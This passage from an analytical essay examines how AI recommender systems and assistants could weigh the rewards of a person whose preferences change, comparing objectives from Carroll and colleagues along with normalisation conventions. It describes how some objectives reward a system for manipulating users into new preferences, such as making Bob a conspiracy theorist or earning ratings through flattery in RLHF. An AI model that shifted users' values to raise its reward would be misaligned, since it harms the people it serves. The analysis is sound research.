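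To resolve the ambiguity, the system needs a rule for combining the two Bobs' rewards. One candidate is to score each day by the reward function Bob has on that day and add up the scores. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, and argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time do something similar. Over H days the totals are

never show: 10H
always show: −100 + 100(H − 1)

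Over two days, doing nothing scores 20 and showing Bob conspiracy content scores 0. Over three days, doing nothing scores 30 and showing him the content scores 100, so the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever it plans more than two days ahead.

Now multiply conspiracist Bob's rewards by c. If he chooses without error, he behaves the same for any positive c, but the total for showing becomes −100 + 100c(H − 1). With c at one fifth, the two policies tie at 12 days and showing wins after that. With c at one tenth, showing is worth 10H − 110, which is 110 short of doing nothing however long the system runs. (If doing nothing were worth 0 to natural Bob instead of 10, showing would break even at 11 days.)

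Carroll and colleagues prove a result about people who change permanently from one reward function to another. Over a long enough period, real-time reward favours causing the change if the person's average reward afterwards can exceed the best average without it. The same arithmetic applies to Bob, although he can change back. His averages are 100c and 10, so we can't tell from his choices whether the condition holds.

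The zero point of each self's reward scale also matters. In another of their examples, a person's reward is 5 if the system does nothing and 0 if it influences her. Once she has changed, the rewards are 25 and 20. Both selves would rather the system did nothing, yet a system that adds up real-time rewards influences her at every step but the last, to keep her in the state with higher rewards. Subtracting 20 from both rewards in the changed state doesn't alter her preferences there, but the system then never influences her.

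Even a known scale might not settle what to do. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who has the same numbers as Bob. She is lying tired on a couch, scrolling through her phone, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she is energised, she wants it to nudge her every time. Many people would side with energised Diana and with natural Bob, but no rule that uses only the numbers can do both.

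### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules of this kind, which they call objectives. The table shows what each does for Bob over 30 days if he starts in his natural state, and what it does if we divide conspiracist Bob's rewards by 20.

| Objective | Whose rewards count | Original rewards | Conspiracist Bob's rewards divided by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Each day's Bob scores that day | Show | Do nothing |
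| Final | Bob at the end scores every day | Show | Do nothing |
| Initial | Bob at the start scores every day | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Natural shifts | Each day's score comes from the Bob there would have been without the system | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but the system may not alter how Bob changes | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Myopic | Today's Bob scores today, and nothing later counts | Do nothing | Do nothing |
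| Privileged | One chosen Bob scores every day | Whatever he wants | Whatever he wants |
| ParetoUD | Each Bob scores every day, and neither may end up worse off than if the system did nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Only the first two rows depend on the scale, but Bob is a simple case because he stays the same if the system leaves him alone. The smoker's craving comes and goes even if the system does nothing. The natural-shifts and constrained objectives would sum over her craving days and her free days, so a system using either one would need a common scale to decide whether to keep cigarettes in her house.

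Most people would want the system to do nothing in Bob's case, but Carroll and colleagues find that every objective either gives the system a reason to influence people in ways that look undesirable or is so cautious that it often permits only inaction. They acknowledge that they are using their own judgement about which influence looks undesirable.

### Fixing the scale by convention

Philosophers have a similar problem when they compare utilities across people or the stakes according to rival moral theories. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, study ways of rescaling each utility function so that some statistic is the same for all of them. The oldest method equalises the range from the worst option to the best, and the one they favour equalises the variance.

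Natural Bob's rewards span 110 and conspiracist Bob's span 200, so we multiply the second set by 0.55 to give them equal range. With only two options, equal variance gives the same factor. If we leave the zero points unchanged, showing Bob conspiracy theories now scores higher from the fourth day instead of the third.

Suppose the system could also publish Bob's browsing history, which is worth −100 to natural Bob and −1,000 to conspiracist Bob, and which doesn't change his state. The system would never do this under either convention, but the option raises conspiracist Bob's range to 1,100. Equal range then shrinks his rewards to a tenth, and showing never wins, so adding an option the system would never use keeps Bob from becoming a conspiracy theorist. Equal variance multiplies his rewards by about 0.108, and showing wins if the system runs for 133 days or more. Over a year, the system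 therefore treats Bob in opposite ways under the two conventions.

We also need a convention for the zero point, even if both Bobs have a range of 1. If we measure from each Bob's worst option, doing nothing is worth H and showing is worth H − 1, so doing nothing always wins. If we measure from doing nothing, showing is worth −1 + (H − 1), so it wins if H is more than two days. Moral theories don't have this problem, because each theory scores every option and a constant added to all its scores cancels out. Under real-time reward, the constant doesn't cancel, because each Bob scores only the days on which he exists.

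MacAskill and his co-authors judge conventions for comparing moral theories by whether they give equally credible theories an equal say. They imagine Sophie, who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism with limits on how good or bad things can be, and 1% confident that lying is absolutely wrong. If the range from best to worst is made equal for both theories, a lie is as bad on the second as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so Sophie must not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family. They tentatively prefer to equalise the variance of each theory's values, which follows from reasonable assumptions under two different formal versions of equal say.

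Stuart Armstrong reports in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that equal range has the best formal properties. Its result doesn't change when a copy of an existing option is added, or when a situation is split in two by a detail irrelevant to every utility function. Both can change the result under equal variance. Still, Armstrong finds a third convention most appealing, which equalises the distance from the average option to the best. The disagreement remains when these methods are applied to one person's changing values. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, considers the equal-range rule as one of several ways to compare a person's selves.

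For the smoker, equal range means letting R₀ run from 0 to 1, as in the pill calculations, even if her preference on free days is much weaker than a craving. The convention might still be defensible as a fair way to settle a question that has no true answer. MacAskill and his co-authors distinguish that defence from the claim that the convention measures how utilities really compare. But the programmer would be choosing the fairness principle, and the smoker might not accept it.

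Gustafsson also objects to conventions that replace real comparisons. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, he argues that several of them, including equal variance, can prescribe a series of choices that is worse in expected moral value than the opposite choices, according to every theory one finds at all credible.

### Acting only where every scale agrees

A more cautious system could keep every scale that fits the evidence and act only when the act comes out ahead on all of them. Over 30 days, showing Bob conspiracy theories comes out ahead if c is above about 0.14 and behind if it is below. If c could be any positive number, the scales give different results, so the system doesn't show them. But if further evidence established that c was at least one fifth, showing them would come out ahead on every remaining scale, by at least 480 to 300, and the system would show them despite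 natural Bob's objection. Checking every scale protects Bob against a wrong scale, but not if adding up the days is the wrong rule.

ParetoUD, the last objective in the table, is stricter. It requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction according to every reward function the person could come to have, where each function scores the whole period. It then excludes any policy that the system could improve for one self without making it worse for another. Let d₁ and d₂ be how much better the policy is than inaction for each of two selves. The sum c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ is zero or more for all positive c₁ and c₂ only if neither d₁ nor d₂ is negative. So if each self scores the whole period, a system that assumes nothing about the scale has to give every self a veto over policies that are worse than inaction for that self.

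Such a system can still do some good. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor either way. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career the system encouraged, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. Under ParetoUD, the system should therefore encourage one of the two careers, but ParetoUD doesn't determine which.

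The smoker's pill could pass the same test. On every account that fits her prices, a day with the pill is worth 1.5 to her while she is craving, and a day without it is worth 1. If on craving-free days she also approves of taking it during cravings, the assistant can offer it without finding out w or m.

The drawback is that any self can block a change, as tired Diana blocks every nudge. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. They also say that inaction always satisfies it, which isn't quite right, since Taylor's case excludes inaction. Their first objection still seems fair, because people whose preferences change a lot will usually have some possible self who objects.

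It can also be unclear what doing nothing means. If the assistant already reorders the smoker's cigarettes every Friday, doing nothing could mean continuing to reorder them or stopping. No self can veto whichever one the programmer chooses. Carroll and colleagues assume that a do-nothing option exists and admit that it is hard to define in practice.

### Asking when the answer matters

The system could also ask. For Bob over 30 days, it needs to know only whether c is above 0.14, that is, whether a day of conspiracy theories is worth more than about 14 to conspiracist Bob, on the scale where a quiet day is worth 10 to natural Bob. If the system runs for only two days, c would have to exceed 1.2 to change what it does, so a system confident that c is no higher than 1 need not ask. It should ask only when plausible values of c lie on both sides of the threshold, and then a yes or no answer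 is enough.

It isn't obvious whom to ask. Natural Bob doesn't know what it is like to be a conspiracy theorist, and the system would have to create conspiracist Bob to consult him. It could ask people who have experienced both states, such as former conspiracy theorists, though they would be comparing a present state with a remembered one. The smoker is easier to ask because she goes back and forth every week.

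People may also exaggerate if they know what their answer will decide. Carroll and colleagues discuss the idea that natural Bob should rate conspiracy content far below −100 if he doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. But conspiracist Bob could then raise his own rating, natural Bob could lower his again, and this would go on forever.

People can answer the same question differently even when they answer honestly. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, with 60 pairs in each session. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same pair changed between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. People were less consistent when more considerations pulled in opposite directions. This is a problem for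 a system that asks only about close decisions, since people may answer those questions least reliably. Some participants seemed to simplify how they decided as the sessions went on, while others just varied. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average or none of them, and think it depends on why the person changed.

The assistant can make the question easier by starting with something reversible. A one-day pill lets the smoker judge a free day while she is having one, and again during the next craving, before anyone books permanent treatment. A commenter on Armstrong's post similarly proposes giving each rival moral theory some resources now and leaving most of the decision until people better understand how to combine them. The trial doesn't supply a common scale, and asking may change what she wants, as the experiments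 on reflection suggested. But if she says yes in both states, the system doesn't need one.

### Giving one self the last word

The initial, final, myopic and privileged objectives each score an act by one self's preferences at a time, so they need no common scale for scoring. The final objective does need one to choose which self the person will end up as.

Letting the initial self decide seems to remove any reason to manipulate people, but it can keep them from changing for the better. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system arrives, the system will keep him one and turn him back if he recovers. It can also push people towards lives they will dislike. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he knows it might not make him happy. A system that follows his initial preferences motivates him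 to become one and to remain one, even though he rates every day as a poet at −10. Carroll and colleagues point out that training a system on a model of someone's preferences at one time can have this effect.

The final self is easier to manipulate, because the system helps to shape the values that self will judge by. A system that maximises the verdict Bob would give at the end as a conspiracy theorist will make him one, even if it has only one day to act. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to RLHF, where people rate an answer after reading it, so an answer can earn a good rating by flattering them. Governments have the same problem with nudges, which steer people's choices without forbidding any. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses a test that counts a nudge as legitimate if the people it affects judge it so, and the worry that they may approve afterwards only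 because the nudge changed their values.

Following whichever self is present avoids both problems, but it can leave the person worse off by the standards of both selves. Suppose that on a craving day the smoker has the assistant cancel her appointment at the clinic. This is worth 1 to her then, but −10 by the standards of her free days. On a free day she has it throw out the expensive tobacco she has been saving, which is worth 1 to her then, but −10 by the standards of her craving days. After one day of each, she is 9 worse off by either standard. An assistant that gave each self a veto would have refused both requests.

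Sometimes the present self wants to change. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values seriousness in everything but would like to value frivolity a little more, as his friend Gail does. He expects that spending time with her would change him. If an assistant considers only how he ranks evenings now, it will book him something serious, but if it also counts his meta-preference, it will suggest seeing Gail. How many evenings with her it should suggest depends on how strong his wish to change is, so the assistant still has to decide how much weight to give that wish, even though both preferences belong to his present self.

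Reflection data suit this approach better than the other kinds of data do, because they can show which of a person's judgements takes priority without showing by how much. If the smoker says, both while craving and while free of the craving, that her free self should decide about cigarettes, the assistant can follow her free self without knowing w. If each self says that it should decide, somebody else has to choose between them.

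Kanwal and Tran propose limits on what a system may do to a person over time, in place of a single authority. The system tries to increase an estimate of the person's well-being without creating too much conflict between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values, and without leading to a result her final self would regret too much. They call these limits meta-preferences, although the designer sets them. Conspiracist Bob could satisfy both if his values had changed along with his wants, so the further limits they want on manipulating people and distorting their beliefs would have to protect him. The limit on conflict can also bring back the problem of scale, because one of the several measures they suggest compares normalised utilities. Another compares only rankings and avoids the problem. They sketch the proposal but report no experiments.

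### Dropping preferences as the target

Perhaps the problem is asking AI systems to satisfy preferences at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people build their preferences out of reasons and values, that a single utility function may be unable to represent values people can't trade off against each other, and that expected-utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. They would keep reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to measure everything on a single scale. Elsewhere, they want AI systems to follow standards suited to their social roles, such as those of a good assistant, with everyone who has a stake in a system negotiating and agreeing on its standards.

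If they are right about values, there may be no fact about how much the satisfaction of the smoker's free self is worth relative to that of her craving self. In that case, a system would gain nothing by continuing to look for the missing number.

Role standards can also use information that the reward numbers leave out. People who side with natural Bob and with energised Diana probably do so partly because the conspiracy theories are false and the exercise is good for her. A standard for recommender systems could forbid winning people over with falsehoods, and one for personal trainers could allow some nagging of clients who have signed up for it. Neither standard requires comparing a person's two selves.

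Defenders of preference learning can reply that someone still has to find out what the standards are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest eliciting people's normative judgements and teaching systems what evaluative concepts mean. Both would rely on what people say and choose, which can be noisy, insincere or shaped by the question, and a learner would again need a model of how people's judgements produce their answers. A standard for the smoker's assistant would presumably also require it to consider what she wants to want, so it would still have to learn her meta-preferences.

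The reply is right, but a standard may be easier to learn. Only the smoker can provide evidence of how much she cares about her free days, while many people can say how an assistant should treat someone who is trying to quit, and professions such as medicine have written rules for similar cases. A standard can also require less precise information. "Don't make a lasting change to what she wants unless she agrees both while craving and while free" needs two yes-or-no answers from her and no value for w or m. The hard case is a smoker who agrees only on her free days. Requiring her agreement in both states would leave her with her craving, but requiring it only on free days would override what she wants for more than half the week. The people negotiating the standard would have to decide which is worse.
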